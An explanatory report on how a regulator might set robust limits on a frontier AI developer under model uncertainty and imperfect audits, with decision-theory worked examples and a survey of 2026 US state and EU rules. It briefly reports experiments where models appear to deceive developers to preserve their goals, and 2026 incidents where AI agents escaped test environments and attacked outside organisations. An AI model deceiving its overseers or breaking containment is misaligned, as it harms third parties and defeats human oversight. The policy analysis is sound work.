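# Robust Regulation of a Frontier AI Developer under Imperfect Auditing

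## The developer, the auditor and the regulator

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These models write software and help with research, and the developer earns a great deal of money from them. Governments worry that they could also help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out cyberattacks without human supervision. A regulator may respond by setting a limit, a binding cap on how far the developer may go in training or deploying a model. It must set the limit before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. It also depends on an auditor, a public or private body that inspects the developer and reports back but sees less than the developer does.

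Robust regulation is an approach to that problem with roots in control engineering and economics. An engineer who designs an autopilot from an imperfect model of the aircraft wants a controller that still works acceptably if the model is wrong. Similarly, a regulator can look for limits that still work acceptably if its estimate of the risk is wrong. A limit may be fixed, so that it stays the same whatever audits find, or contingent, so that it changes with the findings. Nearly all the evidence for the approach is theoretical or comes from models whose numbers were chosen by judgement. The laws and incidents of 2026 show the setting in which a limit would operate, but very little about how well it would work.

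### What each party wants and sees

The developer gains from scale because a more capable or more widely used model attracts customers and investors, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people with no stake in the company. Lawsuits, concern for its reputation and the consciences of its staff restrain the developer, but outsiders cannot easily measure how much.

The developer also has the best access to information about its models. Its staff can examine unreleased models, training records, internal test results and the logs of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), while outsiders mostly cannot. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers grant deeper access, they typically do so under private contracts,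 and they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

Brundage and colleagues use a more demanding definition of an audit, in which a third party with deep access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety claims and evaluates its practices against relevant standards. They argue for more auditing, and several contributors to the paper have an interest in its proposals because they work at organisations that assess AI models. The paper's account of current access deserves more weight than its proposals, since those organisations have to negotiate that access.

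An auditor wants its fee, its next contract and a reputation for being right, and these aims can conflict when the developer controls the fee and the contract. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, said his colleagues had yet to decide whether to require audits at all, and how to keep an auditor impartial when the company under audit picks and pays it. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said on the same panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure, and against which standard.

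Theorists usually assume that the regulator has one aim, the welfare of society as a whole. Real agencies must also work within budgets, answer to politicians and make do with too few people who understand the technology. Their information comes from company filings, audit reports, incident notices and newspapers. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for giving officials both information-gathering powers and wide discretion, on the ground that no other form of regulation can keep the benefits of AI while avoiding its dangers. It also treats discretion as a risk in itself, which a government should accept only where nothing else would work.

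### Three kinds of ignorance

A regulator of frontier AI faces model uncertainty, meaning that it does not know which probability model of the risk is correct. It is like someone rolling a die that may be loaded, who doesn't know the odds, let alone the outcome. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that there is considerable uncertainty and disagreement about how to identify and measure the risks and when they will arise. They suggest that reducing this uncertainty is arguably the main task of a regulatory regime for now. One of their examples is a set of experiments in which advanced models appear to deceive their developers to preserve their original goals during training. It is disputed whether models would do this in ordinary use.

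Hidden information is what the developer knows and the regulator does not, such as an unreleased model's score on a test of weapons capabilities or a near miss that the developer never disclosed. A rule written for the average developer will therefore be too loose for some and too strict for others, and every developer has a reason to present itself as safe.

The hidden action is the developer's safety effort, meaning whatever it spends to reduce the harm its models cause. This effort costs money and slows releases, and much of it is invisible outside the company. Results are a poor guide to it because, if catastrophes are rare, even a careless developer will get through most years without one.

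An auditor with access to files, staff and models can directly reduce hidden information and hidden action by reading the test scores and checking that the safety team ran the tests it claims to have run. It can do less about model uncertainty. Suppose an auditor establishes that a model completes 30% of a set of simulated break-ins. That result rules out some theories of the risk, but it is consistent with very different estimates of the yearly chance of a disaster, and the developer has no document that would show which estimate is right.

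The developer can be wrong about its own models too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes both cases as breaches of testing environments. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report. In the same report, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, says that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing and that Brussels learned of some cases from the press.

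Virkkunen is an enforcer with a case to build, but the companies' own disclosures are enough to support the narrower point that openness solves the problem of hidden information only to the extent that the developer's beliefs are true. An auditor who had accurately recorded OpenAI's view of its test environment before the attack would have passed a mistake on to the regulator. The likelihood of a catastrophe can't be inferred from these incidents, which were failures of containment and caused far less harm than a catastrophe would.

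They also showed how much an outside inspector may need from the company it inspects. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR worked with a model from the same family that took part in the attack. None of this suggests that METR slanted its findings, but a regulator would want to know about it before relying on them.

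### Scale, harm and effort in a small model

A small invented model shows the conflict of interest precisely. Let L be the scale of development, in arbitrary units, and let the developer's gain be 10L − L²/2. Its marginal gain from scale is 10 − L, so each unit adds less than the one before. A developer that ignores harm chooses L = 10, where the marginal gain is zero.

Each unit of scale also does harm h to other people. Society's payoff is therefore 10L − L²/2 − hL, one more unit is worth 10 − L − h to society, and the best scale is L = 10 − h. (If h is 10 or more, the best scale is zero.)

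| Harm per unit, h | Best scale for society | Society's payoff there | Society's payoff at L = 10 | Loss from no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | −30 | 32 |

The loss in the last column is always h²/2, so doubling h quadruples the loss from leaving the developer unregulated. More generally, society loses d²/2 when the scale is d units above or below the best one. This symmetry comes from the chosen formula, which also assumes that harm grows linearly with scale. Real harm might stay near zero and then jump once a model acquires some dangerous skill.

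The regulator can be ignorant in three ways in the model. If the developer knows h and the regulator does not, the regulator faces hidden information. Safety effort, written e, lowers h, but its cost also reduces society's payoff. If the regulator cannot observe e, it faces hidden action. Under model uncertainty, the regulator is also unsure of the odds of different values of h. If it knew that h was either 2 or 8 with equal odds, it would set L = 10 − 5 = 5, because the payoff is linear in h and only the average would matter. When the odds are in doubt, the regulator has no average to use and needs another rule for choosing L.

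### When a limit binds

A legal cap at L = 12 is binding in the legal sense, because an authority can enforce it. It is not binding in the economic sense, which requires a constraint to change what somebody does, because the developer stops at 10 anyway.

A cap at 6 reduces the developer's gain from 50 to 42. At the cap, one further unit of scale would still be worth 10 − 6 = 4, which economists call the shadow price of the limit. The shadow price is zero for any cap at 10 or above, and it rises as the cap tightens, as does the temptation to cheat. A developer that ignores the cap and goes back to 10 gains 8. If the chance of detection is p and the only consequence is a fine F, the cap holds when p × F is greater than 8. With an even chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 16. A fine of 5 would leave L at 10, however strictly the statute was worded.

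A shortage of chips or an insurer's refusal to cover it can hold a developer back even when no statute does. Public pledges might do the same, including the White House accord of September 2026, which CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes as voluntary and nonbinding.

L also has no agreed measure. Legislators have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually with a threshold of 10²⁶. Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute is a poor proxy for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasons at length before it answers, could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet a compute threshold would almost certainly have missed it. They add that companies may have an incentive to keep models just under the threshold. A cap on compute could therefore bind in both the legal and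 the economic sense while the risk kept growing in other ways.

### Duties and audits in December 2026

The main laws on frontier developers, in Illinois, New York, California and the European Union, primarily require the developers to plan, publish and report. None of these laws sets a maximum scale like the caps in the example.

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, requires audits of frontier AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent duty in California or New York law. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning, and whose group revenue exceeds $500 million a year. From 1 January 2028 they must publish and comply with a safety framework, and each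 year they must retain an independent third party to audit their compliance. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, although the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The public and the state authorities then receive a redacted report.

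The developer writes its own framework. In the example, this means Illinois lets the developer choose its own cap and then holds it to that cap, so an auditor who finds perfect compliance with L = 12 has learned nothing useful. The developer can also revise the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Publicity puts some pressure on the developer not to write a lax rule, but the audit is designed much more to detect hidden action than to judge whether the rule is strict enough.

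The Illinois fines are small. A developer that breaks its own framework, skips the audit or makes a materially false statement can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general may sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours also has a gap. It covers bodily injury, catastrophic harm, and deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk, except deception in tests designed to elicit it. On a plain reading, a break-in at another company's servers during a test would probably not have to be reported if nobody was hurt.

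New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an amended one on 27 March 2026. The largest developers must implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will evaluate these developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, the same as in Illinois. California's maximum under its transparency law, SB 53, is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

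California has meanwhile started to build a supply of AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to act by 1 January 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

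The European Union has the strongest sanctions. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A developer with $10 billion in yearly sales could face a fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The power to restrict access is the closest any of these laws comes to a contingent limit.

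So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escaped agents, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson confirmed only the requests. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts some research activity, and lawyers were disputing its scope in October, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption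 by treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

A federal law could still override the state laws in the United States. No federal statute does so yet (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026), but the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, incident reporting and third-party auditing. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is revising it to displace only weaker state laws, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may proceed without her Republican co-author. The Illinois audit duty could survive under her version if it proved stricter than the federal rule, but the original text might remove it before the first audit is carried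 out.

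## Setting a limit when the risk model may be wrong

Economists and control engineers have developed several rules for choosing a limit without agreed odds for h. In the running example, these rules give limits from 2 to 5. The support for them is mostly mathematical, with some applications in finance and climate policy, and they have no track record in AI regulation.

### Why the odds of catastrophe are disputed

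For most products, a regulator knows which injuries to look for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage is and how much harm it does, and trials can measure how often the drug causes it at a given dose. But many of the possible harms from frontier AI have never happened, and nobody has imagined some of them. An analyst therefore can't list all the events, let alone give each one a probability. The paper calls this deep ambiguity. It goes further than the uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can list the events but don't know their probabilities.

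Even the harms people have already imagined are hard to estimate. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams playing malicious groups planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to how viable their plans were. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have settled on a deadlier weapon or found some other use for the model. Models have also improved a great deal since then. People who think the danger is small can still cite the negative result, but those who think the danger is large can dismiss the exercise as a test of obsolete technology.

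Carpenter and colleagues also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. A forecast based only on cases like the agent escapes of 2026 would not include a catastrophe.

Insurers often model losses using the rate at which events occur and the distribution of losses per event. Carpenter and colleagues propose estimating both for AI by having one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of underwriters assign probabilities and costs to them. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program set a precedent by asking insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. The procedure would probably make experts' assumptions easier to compare, but their estimates would still be judgements.

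Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that policies built on a single forecast tend to fail, either because the parties can't agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or because they agree on assumptions that turn out to be wrong. The decision rules below are meant for a regulator who wants to act while people still disagree about the assumptions.

### Max-min

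The max-min rule is to choose the policy whose worst result, across all the models that the regulator still considers possible, is best. Write W(L, h) for society's payoff and C for the set of probability models. The regulator then picks the L that solves:

maximise over L: the minimum over P in C of E_P[W(L, h)]

Here E_P is the average payoff if model P is correct. The statistician Abraham Wald worked with the same idea in 1950, and Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it its modern foundation in 1989 by deriving it from conditions on how a person ranks uncertain options. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either, because mixing is a hedge. Another is that mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses their ranking. These and some more routine conditions, such as consistency, all hold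 exactly when the person behaves as if they judged every option by its lowest expected payoff across a set of models.

A regulator can't use this theorem to decide which models belong in the set, so it has to defend its set on other grounds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) makes the general point that such theorems can be used to interpret choices but not to recommend them.

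In the running example, a regulator that knows h = 2 sets L = 8. Suppose it knows only that h is from 2 to 8. At any positive scale L, the payoff is lowest when h = 8, so the regulator maximises 10L − L²/2 − 8L = 2L − L²/2. The slope, 2 − L, is zero at L = 2, which guarantees a payoff of at least 2.

A regulator certain that h = 8 would have chosen the same limit. Bielecki, Chen and colleagues (2017) show more generally, in *Adaptive Robust Control Under Model Uncertainty*, that guarding against the worst parameter value is equivalent to guarding against the worst probability distribution over those values. Anyone who settles on a particular distribution will therefore expect to do at least as well.

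### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. It goes back to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, and Manski has done much to develop it for public policy. If L*(h) is the best limit for a given h, the regulator solves:

minimise over L: the maximum over h of [W(L*(h), h) − W(L, h)]

The difference in brackets is the regret. In the example, the best limit is L*(h) = 10 − h, and a limit d units away from it has a regret of d²/2. As h rises from 2 to 8, the best limit falls from 8 to 2. Setting L = 5 keeps the limit within 3 units of the best one, so the largest regret is 9/2 = 4.5. Any other limit is more than 3 units from one end of that range, so its largest regret is higher.

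A regulator that expected h to be 5, the midpoint of the range, would set the same limit. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds a similar result for the choice between a status quo of known value and a new policy whose value lies within known bounds. Minimax regret leads to the same choice there as assuming the new policy's value is the midpoint of those bounds. Max-min selects the status quo whatever the data show, because the new policy could always turn out worse.

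Manski illustrates the difference between the rules with two medical treatments. Suppose survival is between 40% and 60% under treatment A, and between 30% and 90% under B. Max-min selects A because its lowest possible survival rate is higher. Choosing A could reduce survival by up to 90 − 40 = 50 points compared with B, while choosing B could reduce it by up to 60 − 30 = 30 points compared with A, so minimax regret selects B. If the planner can split the patients, minimax regret gives B to 50/(50 + 30) of them, or 62.5%. The split limits the damage from being wrong in either direction, as L = 5 does in the running example.

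Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice between the others, an awkward property that *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces back to the reception of Savage's paper. Suppose a legislature is considering only L = 4 and L = 5, and h is either 2 or 8. The payoffs are 24 and 0 for L = 4, and 27.5 and −2.5 for L = 5. The largest regret is 3.5 for L = 4 and 2.5 for L = 5, so the rule selects 5. Then somebody proposes L = 2, with payoffs of 14 and 2. The best available result at h = 8 rises from 0 to 2, which raises the largest regret of L = 5 to 4.5 and leaves that of L = 4 at 3.5. The rule now selects 4, so proposing L = 2 has tightened the limit even though its own largest regret, 13.5, is far too high for it to be selected. A lobbyist could exploit this, though a new option can change the decision only if it would be the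 best one in some scenario.

### The multiplier rule

Max-min and minimax regret both require a hard edge. If the range for h stops at 8, a value of 7.9 counts in full and a value of 8.1 not at all. The multiplier rule replaces the edge with a slope. The regulator starts from one reference model, q, and chooses the policy that does best against an imagined opponent who may distort the model but pays a penalty for distance from it:

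maximise over L: the minimum over p of { E_p[W(L, h)] + κ R(p‖q) }

R(p‖q) is the relative entropy of the distorted model p from the reference model q, and κ is the weight of the penalty. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the rule into economics in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), building on control theory from the 1970s. When κ is very large, the opponent can hardly move p away from q, and the regulator nearly maximises the ordinary expected payoff, as *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains. A small κ represents a regulator with serious doubts about its own model.

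Relative entropy measures how much evidence each observation would provide, on average, against the reference model q if the distorted model p were true. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under p and its probability under q, with outcomes weighted by their probability under p. The result is zero if the models agree and grows as they diverge. Swapping p and q can change the result, so relative entropy isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

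Relative entropy can be small even when a rare event becomes many times more likely. Changing a fair coin into one that lands heads 60% of the time has a relative entropy of about 0.020, while raising the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 has one of about 0.014. The tenfold increase counts as the smaller distortion because most years pass without a catastrophe under both models. An opponent who wants to hurt a regulator of frontier AI can therefore make disasters much more likely while distorting the risk model only slightly.

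Another weakness of the measure is that the multiplier rule provides no protection against the unimagined harms that worry Carpenter and colleagues. In the mathematics set out in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021), the penalty is infinite for any model that allows something the reference model treats as impossible. The opponent can therefore make an imagined disaster more likely, but it can't add one that the regulator left out.

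For the running example, let the reference model be that h is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 4, and let κ = 4. (The normal distribution gives some probability to negative h, where development benefits outsiders, but it keeps the algebra short.) The opponent's best distortion is to shift the mean by m. This adds mL to expected harm and has a relative entropy of m²/(2 × 4), so the opponent weighs a gain of mL against a penalty of 4m²/8 = m²/2 and chooses m = L. The opponent distorts the model more at a larger scale because the same shift in the mean then does more harm.

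Putting m = L back into the formula leaves the regulator with 8L − L²/2 − L²/2, or 8L − L². The best limit is L = 4. With a general κ the formula is:

L = (10 − 2)/(1 + 4/κ)

At L = 4, the opponent has raised mean harm from 2 to 6, and 10 − 6 = 4. A regulator that was certain mean harm was 6 would therefore set the same limit. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes this equivalence in finance. To explain American share prices with a standard model, Thomas Tallarini had to assume that investors' risk aversion was about 50 or 75, values that most economists consider absurdly high. Barillas and colleagues showed in 2009 that modest doubts about the model of consumption growth could account for much of the same behaviour. A regulator would face the reverse problem, because critics who saw only its limit could not tell whether it was hedging against error or was pessimistic about AI.

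### How large should the penalty be?

κ has no natural unit, and a regulator could justify almost any limit below 8 by picking a suitable value. Hansen and Sargent address this by asking which models a statistician could not reliably tell apart using the available data. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) recommends detection error probabilities for this, and *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (Hansen, Sargent and Wang) uses them to set the one parameter that governs the preference for robustness.

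In the test, data are generated from either the reference model or the opponent's distorted model, and a statistician picks whichever model makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the average chance that the statistician picks the wrong one. At 50%, the data do not help tell the models apart. Near zero, the regulator could already have rejected the distorted model using existing data, so it has no reason to guard against it. The regulator chooses an error probability that it considers reasonable and lowers κ until the opponent's model reaches it.

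In the example, the two models have means of 2 and 6 and a standard deviation of 2. With a single observation of h, the statistician guesses the higher mean whenever h is above 4 and is wrong about 16% of the time. With four independent observations, the error falls to about 2%. A regulator that wanted to keep the error at 16% could then allow the opponent a shift of only 2, which corresponds to κ = 12 and a limit of 6. More data would therefore loosen the limit even though the reference model stayed the same.

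Macroeconomists can run this test on decades of consumption figures, but a regulator of frontier AI has almost no data to run it on. The probability of twenty years without a catastrophe is 98% if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, and still 82% if it is 1 in 100, so such a record would barely help distinguish the models. The test would therefore exclude very few pessimistic models, and it could justify a κ so small that the limit came close to a ban. It is more useful for frequent harms, such as fraud or minor security breaches.

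A regulator can also use relative entropy to limit which models it considers. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) studies a decision maker who considers every model within a given relative entropy of the reference model, and connects this approach to Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min. In the example, the opponent's model has a relative entropy of 2. If the regulator considers every model with a relative entropy of up to 2 and applies max-min, it again arrives at L = 4.

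The regulator may also want to give different kinds of doubt different weights. Suppose that 3 of the 4 units of variance come from disagreement between rival models of AI harm, and 1 unit comes from chance within each model. With κ = 4 for both, the limit is 4. If the regulator trusts each model's probabilities and doubts only which model is right, the limit rises to 8/(1 + 3/4), or about 4.6. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves that the two kinds of doubt can be combined into one relative-entropy criterion exactly when both have the same weight.

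### The price of caution

All three rules cost something when the feared model is false, and so does ignoring them when it is true.

| Rule | Limit | Payoff if h = 2 | Payoff if h = 8 | Largest regret, h from 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust h = 2 | 8 | 32 | −16 | 18 |
| Minimax regret | 5 | 27.5 | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| Multiplier, κ = 4 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 8 |
| Max-min | 2 | 14 | 2 | 18 |

If h is really 2, the max-min limit yields 14 instead of 32. If h is really 8, the limit chosen by assuming h = 2 yields −16 instead of 2. Choosing the wrong limit lowers the result by 18 in either case. Max-min still selects L = 2 because it considers only the worst result under each limit, which is 2 for L = 2 and −16 for the other.

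Moving from L = 5 to L = 2 gains 4.5 if h is 8 and loses 13.5 if h is 2. If those were the only two possibilities, the stricter limit would do better on average only if the chance of h = 8 were above 75%. A regulator that refuses to state any odds and applies max-min therefore acts as if it thought h = 8 was much more likely than h = 2.

There is a case for doing so anyway. The example weighs a unit of lost benefit the same as a unit of harm, and it assumes society can recover from a payoff of −16. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would kill people who gained little from the technology, and nobody could reverse it the following year. Someone who gives such losses much more weight can include that weight in W, which makes the other rules stricter too, or can treat it as a reason to prefer max-min. The table also assumes that the developer spends the same amount on safety under every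 limit. If safety spending changes with the limit, the rules can disagree in other ways.

### When a robust limit is looser

In the examples so far, doubt has always led the regulator to set a tighter limit, because the regulator was unsure only about the harm from development. Holding development back could also cause harm that the regulator cannot measure well, such as by delaying new medicines or tools that find security holes before attackers do.

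Suppose the regulator knows that h = 6, and would set L = 4 if restraint did no damage of its own. It then learns that each unit of restraint might cost society an extra c, somewhere between 0 and 3, charged on the gap 10 − L. Society's payoff becomes:

10L − L²/2 − 6L − c(10 − L)

For any limit below 10, the worst value of c is 3. The payoff is then 7L − L²/2 − 30, which is largest at L = 7, so the max-min limit is 7. Max-min, which lowered the limit from 8 to 2 earlier, raises it here from 4 to 7. Minimax regret gives 5.5, halfway between the best limits for c = 0 and c = 3. If the regulator knows only that h is between 2 and 8 and c is between 0 and 3, the max-min limit is 5.

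Central banks face the same ambiguity. The economist William Brainard showed in the 1960s that a bank unsure how strongly its interest rate affects the economy should generally move the rate less, but robust-control models often recommended larger moves. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes these as opposite adjustments to the same baseline response, each depending on what the modeller holds fixed. It also cites Onatski and Williams (2003), who suggested that the large moves probably came from setups that gave too much weight to uncertainty about slow changes in the economy. Advocates and opponents of strict AI limits can therefore both appeal to robustness, and their disagreement is really about which assumptions to doubt.

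### Which models belong in the set

The max-min limit depends entirely on the most pessimistic model that the regulator admits. If one adviser persuades the regulator to raise the top of the range for h from 8 to 10, the limit falls from 2 to 0, which is a ban. The minimax-regret limit is less sensitive and falls from 5 to 4. Under the multiplier rule, the limit depends mostly on the reference model. Raising that model's mean from 2 to 5 lowers the limit at κ = 4 from 4 to 2.5. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* notes that robust control of this kind still has a centre. People who can't agree on the odds of catastrophe may find it just as hard to agree on where to put it.

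Manski advises building the set from the data and whatever assumptions are credible, and accepting that stronger assumptions narrow the range but make it less credible. He also shows how to combine several sources. Suppose the records of three doctors place a survival rate between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. If their patients would respond alike to the treatment, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The third range sets the lower limit and the second sets the upper limit, although both are wider than the first.

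A regulator could treat estimates of h the same way. If one body of evidence puts h between 2 and 8 and another puts it between 4 and 10, and both measure the same harm, then h is between 4 and 8. Minimax regret tightens the limit from 5 to 4. The max-min limit stays at 2, because the new evidence ruled out only the lowest values of h. If the second body of evidence had instead shown that h can't exceed 6, the max-min limit would have risen to 4 and the minimax-regret limit to 6. A developer facing a max-min regulator can therefore raise its limit only by funding research that rules out the highest values of h.

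Climate scientists have faced the problem of choosing among models for longer. Manski reports that several dozen groups run their own climate models and that nobody has been able to identify the best one. Studies that combine the models have usually averaged results from whichever groups chose to take part into a single projection. The average often beats the typical model on past data, but Manski points out that this may follow from simple algebra and need not reflect forecasting skill. The same caution applies to averaging experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) kept the climate models separate and used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. An AI regulator could use the same method, although AI risk models lack a shared foundation like the basic physics common to climate models.

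In Robust Decision Making, which Mengesha recommends for frontier AI, analysts test each candidate policy against hundreds of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails before they settle on a single rule. In the example, a regulator might require only that society never lose on balance. Every limit up to 4 meets that requirement for h between 2 and 8, and L = 4 does best of these if h is low. The regulator would still have to choose the range of h and the requirement itself.

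Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow for the possibility that every model on the list is wrong. Their criterion lets the opponent start from any listed model and then distort it for a penalty. Max-min and the multiplier rule are both special cases. If the list holds normal models with means from 2 to 8 and variance 4, and κ = 4, the limit is (10 − 8)/(1 + 4/4) = 1. This is stricter than either rule on its own, because the regulator also hedges against errors in the model it already regarded as the worst. The criterion still does not cover harms that nobody has imagined. Manski says that decision theory assumes a complete list of possibilities and does not try to handle any that are missing from it.

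### What if the technology is benign?

Bielecki and colleagues quote an earlier paper's objection that a worst-case policy works well if the worst model is true but can do very badly if the truth is close to the best model, and in that sense isn't robust to error at all. The max-min limit in the example has this problem, losing 18 of the 32 available units when h is 2. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats Manski's earlier criticism that max-min is unreasonably pessimistic and can lead to pathological rules.

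Shrinking the set of models is the most direct reply, and it is hard to argue against when the evidence is good. But a regulator under pressure may drop a model because it is inconvenient. For example, removing every model with h above 6 raises the max-min limit to 4. If h turns out to be 8, society gets 0 when it could have had 2.

A penalty avoids the all-or-nothing decision about each model. At κ = 4 the benign case yields 24, compared with 14 under max-min. But the gain depends on κ, and at κ = 4/3 the multiplier rule also gives L = 2. Nobody has the data to calibrate κ for catastrophic AI harm, so in practice the regulator would decide how much caution it wanted and choose κ to match.

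Bielecki and colleagues prefer to narrow the set of possible models by learning. Their decision maker starts with a wide set, uses each new observation to compute a confidence region (the values that the data so far have not made implausible), and guards only against the worst model inside it. In their construction, the region shrinks toward the true values over time, and the decision maker plans ahead for this shrinkage. Their example is an investor who divides money between a risky asset and a safe one and sees a new return every period. Catastrophes don't provide such a steady supply of data, so a regulator would have to learn from tests, near misses and audits, all of which have errors. A developer may also learn faster than the regulator, which matters for the choice between limits and taxes.

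The regret criterion answers the objection differently, by counting forgone benefits as losses. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* describes it as a reasonable choice when probabilities are hard to assign. The regret limit gives up only 4.5 in the benign case, but society's payoff is −2.5 if h is 8, a loss the max-min limit would have prevented.

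## What an imperfect audit adds

An audit gives the regulator an estimate of h, the harm per unit of scale, before the regulator sets the limit. The estimate may contain random error or it may be biased, and bias is much harder to correct. The arithmetic below is exact for the running example, but nobody has measured the error of a frontier AI audit, so the numbers show only directions and rough proportions.

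### The audit as a signal

Before the audit, the regulator's reference model gives h a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and the multiplier rule with κ = 4 produces a limit of 4. Suppose the auditor reports y, which equals h plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance s². Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the regulator a new variance v and a new mean m:

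v = 1/(1/4 + 1/s²)

m = 2 + (1 − v/4)(y − 2)

The limit formula stays the same, with the new mean and variance in it:

L = (10 − m)/(1 + v/κ)

A reading of y = 2 is neutral because it matches what the regulator already expected. If the error variance is 4, the audit is as informative as everything the regulator knew before, so this reading halves the remaining variance to 2 and raises the limit to 8/1.5, or about 5.3. If the error variance is 4/3, the remaining variance falls to 1 and the limit rises to 6.4. With a perfect audit, the limit would be 8.

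Better audits permit looser limits even when, as here, none of the readings is reassuring. They reduce the variance, which limits how far the imagined opponent can raise mean harm. Without an audit, the opponent raises it from 2 to 6. After the first audit the opponent can reach only 4.7, and after the more precise one only 3.6.

A moderately bad audit reading can also loosen the limit. With an error variance of 4, a reading of 4 loosens the limit to 4.7. A reading of 6, the mean that the regulator was already guarding against, leaves it unchanged, and a reading of 8 tightens it to 3.3. If the reference model is right, about 92% of such audits would loosen the limit. Society's average payoff would rise from 24 without an audit to about 29 with the first audit and 32 with the more precise one. Most of the gain from the first audit comes from the looser average limit, and only about a sixth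 comes from matching the limit to each reading.

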